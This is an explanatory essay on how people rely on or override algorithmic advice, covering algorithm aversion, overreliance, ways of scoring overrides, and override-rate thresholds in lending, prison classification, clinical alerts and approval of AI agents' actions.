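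### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite of aversion. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The measure was

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Reliance on advice is scored from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). In one experiment, all participants received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average of earlier participants' answers.

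| Task | Participants | Weight when labelled "algorithm" | Weight when labelled as people's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's position of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one person would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Only the label changed, so the advice was equally good under both labels. The design also removes much of the effect of overconfidence, since people who overrate themselves should discount both kinds of advice. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average wrongly expected aversion.

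Even so, participants gave the algorithm too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. For the best accuracy, participants should have given the person's estimate about half the weight and adopted the algorithm's almost entirely. They relied more on the algorithm, giving it a weight of 0.34 compared with 0.24 for the person, but they fell further short of the ideal weight for the algorithm.

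A person can therefore show both appreciation in this sense and aversion as defined here. For example, a dispatcher may respect the model more than she respects her colleagues and still reject its forecasts when they are better than hers.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ partly in whether participants had seen the model make errors. Participants in the appreciation experiments hadn't seen how accurate the advice was. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or were indifferent. Hearing that a model is imperfect seems to matter less than seeing it make errors, since the Zurich participants knew the model's average error and most still chose it.

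Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. The share choosing the algorithm was 88% when the alternative was another participant, but only 66% when it was their own estimate. Experiments with the maths task found a similar gap. In Zurich, 66% chose a fixed model over another person, whereas 32% of the American participants chose one over themselves. The populations and instructions differed between these experiments, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The lower figures are more relevant to override records because operators choose between the system and themselves.

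Experts may be more reluctant to follow algorithms. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, which looks more like confidence in themselves than a dislike of algorithms. They also had worse Brier scores than the online workers when the advice came from an algorithm. But the accuracy comparison covers only three events, too few to show that experts generally lose accuracy by ignoring algorithms. On one of them, the advice was a 12% chance of something that then happened.

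People's preference for human or AI judgment also depends on the task. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined 163 earlier studies and found that people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and saw no need to treat the case individually. Otherwise, they preferred people. The 2015 studies show a similar pattern. Participants thought people were better than the model at treating each student individually, but not at treating each US state individually.

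Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations across 440 measured effects in consumer research, a slightly more negative result. They argue that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, is changing quickly, and often results from the way researchers study it. Only about 15% of the effects concerned behaviour, and what consumers say about AI is weak evidence of what a loan officer will do with a forecast she sees every day.

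*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23, which is usually considered small.

### An operator who never finds out

Someone can keep overruling a better system without disliking it. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model. In the model, a doctor uses a machine's help to decide whether to order biopsies. She starts with an open mind about whether the machine is better than she is, and revises her opinion as results arrive. But she learns whether a patient has cancer only if she orders a biopsy, so she learns nothing about the machine from the other patients.

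Suppose the machine is one of two types. The better type detects 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. The worse type detects 80% and gives a false alarm for 20%. The doctor's own accuracy is between the two. The machine is in fact the better type, and she begins by following its advice. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer.

| Machine's advice | Patients | Does she learn the result? | Effect on the odds that the machine is the better type |
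|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 90 | Yes | × 1.125 each |
| False alarm | 90 | Yes | × 0.5 each |
| Correct all-clear | 810 | No | would be × 1.125 each |
| Missed cancer | 10 | No | would be × 0.5 each |

The multipliers compare how often each type of machine would give that advice. For example, a false alarm is half as likely from the better type, so it halves the odds that the machine is the better type. If the doctor saw all 1,000 results, she would become almost certain that it was. But she sees only the alarms, half of which are false, so her trust in the machine collapses.

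Once her trust is low enough, she starts ordering biopsies on her own judgement. She can then check the machine's advice against the result whether or not it recommended a biopsy, which gives her a fairer sample of its work. Her trust recovers and she follows the machine again, until the false alarms lower it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle continues forever if few enough cases call for action, which with the numbers here means that fewer than about 40% of patients have cancer.

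The opposite failure is also possible. If the machine is the worse type and more than about 60% of patients have cancer, most of the alarms the doctor checks will be correct, so she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

This is a theoretical result, and real doctors may learn in other ways. The doctor in the model ignores some useful evidence, such as how often the machine raises an alarm. But the basic problem exists wherever people see only a selected set of outcomes. A loan officer sees the defaults among the people she approves on the system's advice, but never the defaults the system prevented. The remedy is to show her outcomes for a fair sample of cases, since persuading her to trust the system wouldn't correct the bias in what she sees.

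That remedy could conflict with the 2015 experiments, in which seeing results made people less willing to use the algorithm. Those participants saw results one forecast at a time, so the studies don't show whether a running total of the human's and the algorithm's errors would have worked better.

### Aversion in an override record

A dispatcher averse to the model should have a positive mean D, because she replaces forecasts better than her own. A positive D has many other causes, such as noise or the habit of giving every hunch the same weight, so the analyst needs evidence of how she responds to the system's performance. If the experiments are a guide, she should override more after she sees the system make an error, and its overall record should have little effect on her.

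Suppose the analyst calls it a visible error when a parcel arrives late after a forecast of 0.10 or less. Even a perfectly calibrated model will produce these regularly. The check could run as follows:

1. Compare override rates just after a visible error with override rates at other times, for parcels with similar forecasts. Suppose the dispatcher overrides 24 of 100 parcels after an error and 8 of 100 otherwise. The gap of 16 points is about three standard errors.
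2. Compare mean D for the two sets of overrides. Late parcels often come in clusters, so overriding more after one may be sensible. The extra overrides suggest aversion only if they score worse than the forecasts they replaced. With 24 and 8 overrides, the analyst would need to wait for more data.
3. Look at what she does after a bad override of her own. Someone who merely reacts to bad news should become more cautious about her own forecasts too. In the 2015 studies, people were much more forgiving of themselves.
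4. Show her the paired scores over several months, and see whether she overrides less where the model has beaten her. If she has never seen those scores, her failure to respond to them says nothing about her attitude.

An overconfident dispatcher, unlike an algorithm-averse one, should discount a colleague's forecasts as heavily as the model's. The firm could test this by showing her a colleague's forecast for some parcels. A dispatcher who wants control may make many small changes whether or not the model has just made an error, and her mean D may be close to zero.

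### When the system really has got worse

The hardest case is an operator who starts overriding after an error because the system has drifted, meaning the world has changed since the firm built the model. Suppose a new depot opens, and parcels that the model still gives a 0.20 chance of being late are now late half the time. A dispatcher sees one arrive late and begins raising these forecasts to 0.40.

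The operator now overrides the model more often after a visible error and ignores its long record of accuracy, which comes from conditions that no longer exist. Her overrides have a mean D of −0.08, so they are improving the forecasts. If conditions had not changed, the same overrides would have a mean D of +0.04 and would make the forecasts worse.

It takes many scored overrides to tell whether the model has drifted or the operator is rejecting better forecasts. About 25 independent overrides would put her advantage two standard errors from zero if the model has drifted, and about 64 would show that she was doing harm if it hasn't. The analyst can often find out sooner by checking the model, because that check can use every parcel, including those whose forecasts the operator accepted. If 20 of 40 parcels given a 0.20 chance of arriving late do so, instead of the expected 8, the excess is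 nearly five standard deviations. A single storm could also cause that, so the parcels should come from several days.

Whether she had good reason to override is separate from whether she turned out to be right. Suppose there was a 1% chance beforehand that the model had drifted in this way. One late parcel raises that to about 2.5%, which would justify a forecast of 0.21. Five late parcels in a row raise it to about 50%, which would justify 0.35. Typing 0.40 after one late parcel is an overreaction, even if the drift turns out to be real.

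One episode can't show which kind of operator she is. Suppose she loses faith in the model 20 times, and the drift is real only once. If each episode lasts ten overrides, her mean D is +0.034, so her caution has reduced accuracy overall. Her suspicion is most valuable in a firm that doesn't monitor its own model, where nobody else may notice the real drift. If she corrects that drift for 200 overrides, she removes 16 points of squared error, while the false alarms add only 7.6.

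If the firm repairs the model and she goes back to accepting its forecasts once she has seen evidence that they are accurate again, her distrust was probably a response to the drift. If she keeps overriding and her mean D turns positive, she is now rejecting better forecasts, whatever first made her doubt them.

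## Overreliance: accepting forecasts that are wrong

An operator who distrusts a good system will make bad overrides, but one who trusts a system too much may make no overrides to score. If a dispatcher accepts all 200 of a day's forecasts, her mean D is undefined.

Suppose a flood closes a road. The model has no data on the flood and gives 40 parcels a 0.20 chance of being late. The dispatcher heard about the flood on the radio, but she accepts all 40 forecasts, and 32 of the parcels arrive late. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.52, which would have been 0.16 if she had changed each forecast to 0.80. Her override score doesn't include forecasts she accepted, so if she also made ten good overrides that morning, she would look like one of the firm's best dispatchers.

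### When accepting a forecast is a mistake

Accepting a forecast is overreliance only if the forecast was wrong and the operator could have known. A forecast of 0.20 for late delivery isn't wrong just because the parcel arrives late. It is wrong if the facts available at the time, such as the flood, supported a clearly different probability.

The second condition separates overreliance from justified trust. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person may learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all of a system's errors are random and it is more accurate than the operator on average, she should accept every forecast, including the wrong ones, because nobody in her position could do better.

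Some forecast errors are visible only across many cases. If the model is five points too low on every route, an analyst with a month of outcomes can detect the error, but a dispatcher looking at single parcels can't. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone checks individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers look for problems such as drift across many cases. A firm shouldn't blame its dispatchers for missing errors that only systemic oversight could catch.

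### Asking for a forecast first

To find out what an operator gives up by accepting, the firm can ask for her forecast before it shows her the model's:

1. The software picks a random sample of parcels.
2. For each one, the dispatcher sees the facts without the model's forecast and types her own first forecast, h₀.
3. The screen shows the model's forecast, f, and she accepts or changes it.
4. When the outcome is known, the analyst calculates the cost of each acceptance:

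A = (f − y)² − (h₀ − y)²

When A is positive, the operator would have done better to keep her first forecast. Suppose she first types 0.50 for each of 100 parcels, sees that the model's forecast is 0.20, and accepts it. If 45 parcels are late, A averages +0.06, so accepting made her forecasts worse on average. If 20 are late, A averages −0.09, so accepting improved them on average. The break-even frequency is again the midpoint of the two forecasts, 35%.

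Asking for a first forecast can change the behaviour the firm wants to measure. Green and Chen found that people who had to forecast before seeing a risk tool's number made better first forecasts than people who never saw the tool, apparently because they had learned from its earlier forecasts. A dispatcher who has just formed her own opinion may also be more willing to question the model, so the sampled parcels could understate how much she relies on it for other parcels.

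### Planted errors and blind review

Serious errors may be too rare to study in ordinary work. If one forecast in a hundred is badly wrong, 200 parcels contain about two chances to catch a mistake. The firm can create more by planting errors:

1. Take old parcels whose records contain a decisive fact, such as a closed road.
2. Replace the model's forecast with one that the fact contradicts, such as 0.10 where 0.80 would be reasonable.
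3. Mix these parcels into the queue with old parcels whose forecasts are sound.
4. Count how many of each kind the dispatcher changes, and block any messages to customers.

The sound forecasts are necessary because a dispatcher who changed every forecast would catch every planted error. A dispatcher who corrects 14 of 20 planted errors and changes 2 of 20 sound forecasts can tell them apart, but one who corrects 14 errors and changes 13 sound forecasts probably can't. The 70% correction rate is itself a rough estimate, because with 20 cases its standard error is about 10 percentage points.

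Airport security services use the same idea when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The faulty scores in Allegheny County's child-abuse screening were an accidental version of this test. Planted errors have to be fairly rare, or the dispatcher will become more suspicious than usual. The test also covers only the kinds of error that the firm thought to plant.

An analyst can use blind review to study real errors. She draws a random sample of parcels for which a dispatcher accepted the model's forecast, and gives other dispatchers the facts on file at the time, without the forecast or the outcome. If the reviewers' forecasts are more accurate than the model's, the first dispatcher had useful information that she didn't act on. If they aren't, her acceptances were probably justified, including those that turned out badly. Reviewers should have no more time per parcel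 than the first dispatcher had. They will also miss anything she knew that wasn't on file, such as a flood she heard about on the radio.

### Right advice accepted and wrong advice rejected

When operators choose actions and record a first decision, two shares summarise how they respond to disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues define them this way:

right advice accepted = times the person switched to right advice / times the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

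wrong advice rejected = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

They call the first share "relative AI reliance" and the second "relative self-reliance". In the earlier formula for an advised person's accuracy, the first is g and the second is 1 − w.

Schemmer and colleagues measured both shares in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews before and after seeing the system's advice, half of which was wrong by design. For some participants, the system also highlighted the words that had influenced its advice.

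| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Highlighting seems to have helped people accept right advice (p = 0.05), without a clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. But these people mostly relied on the system too little. The system was normally right 86% of the time. If the shares in the first column held at that level of accuracy, the formula gives an advised person an accuracy of about 65%. In the experiment, the advice was right only half the time, so the participants' caution lowered their accuracy much less than it would in ordinary use.

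A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a lower rate of correction. Participants correctly overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases without a written explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2 to 4 percentage points, but according to the paper, this is not evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

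### Relying too much and relying in the wrong places

It can be a mistake to tell someone to trust a system less because she accepts most of its wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in how researchers usually interpret such results. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But most of their errors may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

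Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up following the system. They then separate two kinds of loss. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. (This is about telling good advice from bad, and has nothing to do with discrimination against groups of people.)

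Suppose Hana and Ivan each review 500 parcels. They decide alone whether to send a warning, see the model's recommendation, and then make a final decision. Each of them disagrees with the model at first on 100 parcels:

- 60 are ordinary parcels. The model is right about 54 and the dispatcher about 6.
- 40 are on routes with roadworks that the model doesn't know about. The model is right about 10 and the dispatcher about 30.

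Always following the model would give 64 right decisions, and never following it would give 36. The better of these, 64, is the baseline. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on ordinary parcels and overrule it where there are roadworks, for a benchmark of 54 + 30 = 84 right decisions. Choosing when to follow the model and when to overrule it can therefore add at most 20 right decisions to the baseline.

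Hana follows the model on all 60 ordinary parcels and on 20 of the 40 with roadworks. Ivan follows it on 40 ordinary parcels and 20 with roadworks. Within each kind of parcel, neither can tell when the model is right. The two losses, as shares of the possible gain, are

reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at that level of reliance) / 20

discrimination loss = (best possible score at that level of reliance − actual score) / 20

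| | Times the model was followed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana | 80 | 92% | 42% | 74 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ivan | 60 | 64% | 47% | 58 | 0 | 1.3 |

Hana follows the model 20 times too often. Nobody who followed it 80 times could expect to do better than 74, so all of her loss comes from how much she relies on it. Ivan follows it as often as the ideal decision-maker, but on the wrong parcels, and he would have done better to accept everything. A manager who looked only at how often each of them rejected wrong advice would prefer Ivan. Hana needs to trust the model less when there are roadworks. General advice to trust the model more, or to trust it less, wouldn't teach Ivan to base his decision on roadworks.

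A simple agreement rate shows almost none of this. If Hana and Ivan never change a decision that matches the model's, Hana's final decisions agree with it on 480 of 500 parcels (96%) and Ivan's on 460 (92%). *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this rate the agreement fraction. It also uses a "switch fraction", which counts only initial disagreements and is 80% for Hana and 60% for Ivan.

The benchmark is harder to calculate when cases don't fall into two clear kinds. If every case has a unique description, a computer can match each description to its outcome and appear to predict every outcome correctly. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and test those choices on cases they had set aside. A firm could avoid much of the problem by defining a few kinds of parcel before it looks at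 the outcomes. The benchmark also assumes that the ideal decision-maker picks one of two answers. That suits actions better than probabilities, because a forecast between the two can score better than either.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments this way. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help, and suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. They did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would have, but the extra reliance hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little over always following the AI, so the participants' failure to beat it is weak evidence about people in general.

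In the third experiment, people estimated a defendant's chance of rearrest and also predicted yes or no. They did better on the probabilities than on the yes-or-no question, which is another reason to ask operators for a probability. Their accuracy did not clearly depend on whether they saw the AI's number before or after making their own forecast.

### Laypeople with a risk score

In Green and Chen's experiments, 1,156 online workers forecast whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial, and 732 forecast whether borrowers would default. Each person forecast 40 cases and earned more for a better Brier score. These are the main results, converted so that lower is better:

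| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People who never saw the risk tool's forecast | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| People who saw it | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| People who made their own forecast first, then saw it | 0.218 | 0.187 |
| People who saw it, and also saw each outcome afterwards | 0.249 | 0.221 |
| Risk tool alone | 0.197 | 0.177 |

Every group did worse than the tool alone. Groups that matched its forecast more often tended to score better, so on average these people relied on it too little.

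Participants were also poor at judging when to rely on the tool. Green and Chen tested this in ten groups, five for each task. Only one group gave the tool's forecasts more weight when they were more accurate, and three gave them less. Some of this was unavoidable, because a forecast of 0.30 scores badly whenever the event happens, and the case file may contain no hint that it will. Participants saw little that the tool hadn't already used, so they had few ways to spot its errors. Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the three groups that gave more accurate forecasts less weight.

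Seeing the outcomes made people's forecasts worse. In the bail task, 42.9% of people who were going to receive feedback matched the tool on their first forecast, but the rate averaged 26.4% on later forecasts. Many moved towards forecasts of 0% and 100%, apparently because each outcome they saw was a yes or no.

The same person can also rely on a system too much for one group and too little for another. When the tool's bail forecast was higher than people's own forecasts tended to be, participants gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and only 0.12 for white defendants. Asking participants for their own forecast first narrowed this gap from 0.38 to 0.07, so prior forecasts can help reduce the disparity as well as measure it.

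### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

Warning people about a flaw may not be enough to make them correct it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports how the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 other people did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left them out.

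Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned money based on how well one of the people they chose performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic version. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate. That group still followed it as often as others followed the fair version, and human oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in line with their own preferences.

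The professionals followed the two versions equally often, but they may not have followed either very often. EU Policy Lab (2024), the part of the Joint Research Centre that publicised the study, wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice. The equal rates are therefore better evidence that the professionals didn't distinguish between the two systems than that they deferred to them.

It also isn't clear that the professionals were overrelying in the sense used here. The generic version was more accurate, at about 92% against 85% for the fair one, although the researchers didn't check either figure on a separate set of applicants. The professionals earned more by choosing better performers, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some may have accepted discriminatory advice because they thought it would pay. Better error detection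 wouldn't change that, but clear rules on when to override might. Participants asked for better guidance on this.

### Accepting to avoid blame

An operator may also accept a recommendation she doubts because it protects her if things go wrong. Albright uses this to explain why lenient recommendations made bail judges more lenient. The study used a June 2011 policy change in Kentucky. Judges could already see each defendant's risk level, and the new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail when the risk was low or moderate.

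The policy as a whole raised lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants by about 50%. Some of the increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, which the policy now required them to consider, but Albright attributes most of it to the recommendation itself. A judge who follows a recommendation can share blame for a bad outcome with the recommendation's designers. The study doesn't show whether the recommendations were right, so the increase isn't necessarily overreliance.

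Blame could easily cause overreliance. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the model's recommendation is wrong, and her manager criticises a bad override three times as harshly as a bad acceptance. Her expected criticism is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 if she overrides and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she accepts, so she accepts advice she believes is probably wrong. A firm that scores only overrides creates the same incentive, because dispatchers can be sure of avoiding a bad score only by accepting every recommendation.

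### Doctors given faulty advice

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

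The doctors who received faulty advice averaged 73% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower.

The trial is strong evidence that even trained doctors do worse with wrong advice than with correct advice, but weaker evidence that they do worse than they would with no advice. The comparison group received correct recommendations, which may have improved its results and so explain part of the difference. A third group with no AI would have separated the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. The trial was also small, and half of the advice in the altered group was wrong, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate.

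### Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 effects from 106 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

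When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to beat either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. For example, in one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In a study of bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

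Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. The average effect was positive in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, but this estimate is uncertain because only about a tenth of the effects came from such tasks.

The average doesn't show how much of the loss came from overreliance. In Green and Chen's experiments, for instance, people using the tool did worse than the tool alone because they departed from it too often. The studies also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have since overtaken people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, it is now more common for people working with an AI to do worse than the AI alone. Later experiments haven't shown that people have become good at filtering advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants still adopted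 most of the wrong suggestions they saw.

Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of human oversight. At the easiest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the next, the person detects errors and decides whether to override. At the hardest, the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. A dispatcher whose small changes slightly worsen an excellent model's forecasts could still be worth employing if she reliably catches a flood that the model misses.

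### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or sending payments, and often ask a person for permission along the way. Each request is a recommendation that the person can accept or refuse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who receive many of these requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. To judge a request properly, a person may need to follow the agent's plan, its earlier steps and the tools it used, all of which the agent produces faster than anyone can read.

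Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. The programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that people who rarely do a task themselves will lose the skill they need to check it. Their paper argues from other people's studies, and much of the evidence on lost skills comes from other kinds of automation.

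Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Even a rate this high could be reasonable if nearly all the requests are harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Users refuse 70 of the 1,000, which could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are careful or refuse at random.

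Another Anthropic analysis from 2026 suggests that approval is only part of how people supervise agents. New users let Claude Code run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong, instead of checking every step. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

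Planting errors is probably the most practical way to measure overreliance. Asking someone to say what the agent should do before each request would use up much of the time the agent saves. A firm could instead copy a project into an isolated test environment and insert a few harmful requests, such as a command that deletes the wrong folder, among ordinary ones. It could then compare how often users refuse each kind, and check whether they refuse fewer of the harmful ones after an hour of approvals than at the start.

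## Override rates, thresholds and what to do when one is crossed

If Claude Code's users approve 93% of its requests, their override rate is 7%. A manager can calculate this rate the same day, before the outcomes of the decisions are known, so organisations often set thresholds for it. A bank may investigate a loan officer who overrides more than 10% of recommendations, and a compliance department may worry about a reviewer who overrides fewer than 5%.

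An override rate doesn't measure whether the overrides improve the forecasts. Suppose Jonas and Kira each review 200 parcels a day and override 16 of the forecasts, or 8%. Jonas's mean D is +0.08 and Kira's is −0.08. Jonas therefore raises the Brier score of the forecasts the firm uses by 0.0064 (the rate multiplied by mean D), and Kira lowers it by the same amount. A 5% limit would flag both of them, and a 10% limit would flag neither.

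### What the right rate depends on

The system's accuracy limits how many yes-or-no recommendations an operator can usefully reverse. If the system is wrong in a share e of her cases and she overrides a share r, at most e/r of her overrides can be right. Once r is more than twice e, most of her overrides must be mistakes, so they lower accuracy overall. For example, if the system is wrong in 4% of her cases, any override rate above 8% lowers accuracy.

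This is the only case where an override rate proves harm. The proof assumes that both kinds of error are equally serious, and e has to be estimated from the operator's own cases. It doesn't apply to probabilities, because a dispatcher can override every forecast and improve them all by moving each one slightly in the right direction.

Below the ceiling, the best override rate depends on what the operator knows. Suppose the model makes 40 wrong recommendations in 1,000. A dispatcher with enough information to spot ten of them should override 1% of the time, and a colleague who can hear the drivers' radio and spot 30 should override 3%.

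The override rate also depends on how many forecasts fall near the cut-off. Suppose heavy rain adds 0.05 to every parcel's chance of being late, and the model has no data on the rain. With a cut-off of 0.50, a dispatcher who knows about the rain should reverse "no warning" for every parcel with a forecast from 0.45 up to 0.50. If 12% of forecasts on a city route and 1% on a country route fall in that band, she should override 12% of all forecasts on the city route and 1% on the country route, although she is using the same knowledge equally well on both.

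### Credit scoring and the 10% figure

Lenders have used override limits for decades. A bank that uses credit scores approves applicants above a cut-off and refuses the rest. A loan officer makes a "low-side" override by approving someone below the cut-off, and a "high-side" override by refusing someone above it.

The 10% limit most often cited for these overrides has a weak source. In 1999, a reader asked Compliance Action whether examiners looked for discrimination once a lender's overrides passed 10%. Compliance Action replied that this was "the word on the street" about examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, but that it wasn't in the written examination procedures. It advised lenders to start an audit at 5% or less and look for patterns by branch and by loan officer.

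The regulators' own texts are vaguer. The main text of the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists "excessive overrides" among the problems examiners had seen and tells banks to review how overrides perform, but gives no number for what counts as excessive. *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), gives no number either. It warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off, but says the rate may rise for a while after a bank adopts a new scoring system, until staff come to trust it.

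None of these texts offers evidence that lenders with override rates below 10% make better loans than lenders above it. Using 5% as a trigger for an audit is reasonable because checking takes little effort, but there is no support for using either figure to judge a loan officer.

Compliance Action also suggested checking outcomes, which is better, but it chose the wrong comparison. It concluded that if loans the system would have refused make up a disproportionate share of the bad ones, the system is working and the loan officer's judgment is not. Suppose a bank breaks even on loans with a 10% chance of default and sets its cut-off there. Applicants the system would approve default 3% of the time on average, and those the officer approves against its recommendation (low-side overrides) default 7% of the time. Her overrides will be overrepresented among the bad loans, but they are still profitable.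 The bank should compare their default rate with the break-even rate, not with the average for safer customers.

### Prison classification

Prisons in the United States score new arrivals on a points-based form to decide how closely to guard them. *Objective Prison Classification* (Hardyman and Austin, 2021), a guide for the National Institute of Corrections, distinguishes two ways of overriding the score. Non-discretionary overrides apply a policy, such as barring anyone with more than two years left to serve from minimum security. Discretionary overrides reflect the judgement of trained staff about an individual prisoner.

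The guide's "general standard" is that staff should make discretionary overrides in 5 to 15% of cases, about half to a higher custody level and half to a lower one. Its executive summary gives these figures but no evidence that prisons within the range have less violence or fewer escapes.

The half-and-half rule is more useful than the range, because a lopsided record suggests bias in either the form or the staff. But an even split is right only if the form errs equally in both directions. Hardyman and Austin describe agencies that scored women on forms designed for men and relied on discretionary overrides to keep them out of needlessly high custody. Most of those overrides should have been downward. The guide recommends building and testing a separate form for women, which removes the need for these overrides.

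Actual override rates can be far outside the 5 to 15% standard. The University of New Mexico's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* covers February 2024. In one group of 688 prisoners, 447 scored at the lowest custody level, but the prisons placed only 30 there. At least 61% of the group must therefore have been placed at a level other than the one they scored. In another group of 3,399, the figure was at least 43%. Policy overrides, which the standard doesn't cover, may explain many of these placements. Still, when staff or policy set aside a form's result this often, the form has little effect on where prisoners live.

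### Clinical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous drug combinations, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which override rates for medication alerts ranged from 46% to 96%. Banks and prisons would consider even the lowest of these rates a serious problem.

A high override rate may be right when most alerts are false. Suppose ten alerts in 100 point to a real danger. A perfect doctor would override the other 90. A doctor who overrides 95 ignores at least five real dangers, and one who overrides only 60 follows at least 30 false alerts. But a doctor who overrides nine in ten alerts at random also has a rate of 90%, and on average she overrides nine of the ten alerts that point to real dangers.

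To tell the perfect doctor from the random one, researchers use patients' records to judge whether each override was appropriate. Singh and colleagues list several such reviews. A review can work when the decision has changed or hidden the outcome, as long as the reviewers don't know what happened to the patient. But reviewing only the overrides misses the needless warnings that doctors obeyed.

### The rule that a low rate means rubber-stamping

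Compliance guides for AI systems often set both lower and upper thresholds for override rates. According to *Override Rate Analysis*, a rate consistently below 2 to 5% may indicate automation bias, and one above 20 to 30% may mean that the system performs badly or that operators disagree with its logic. Standard Intelligence's *Operational Oversight*, apparently from the same company as the first guide, sets the lower threshold at 2 to 3%. Neither guide cites a supporting study where it states its lower threshold.

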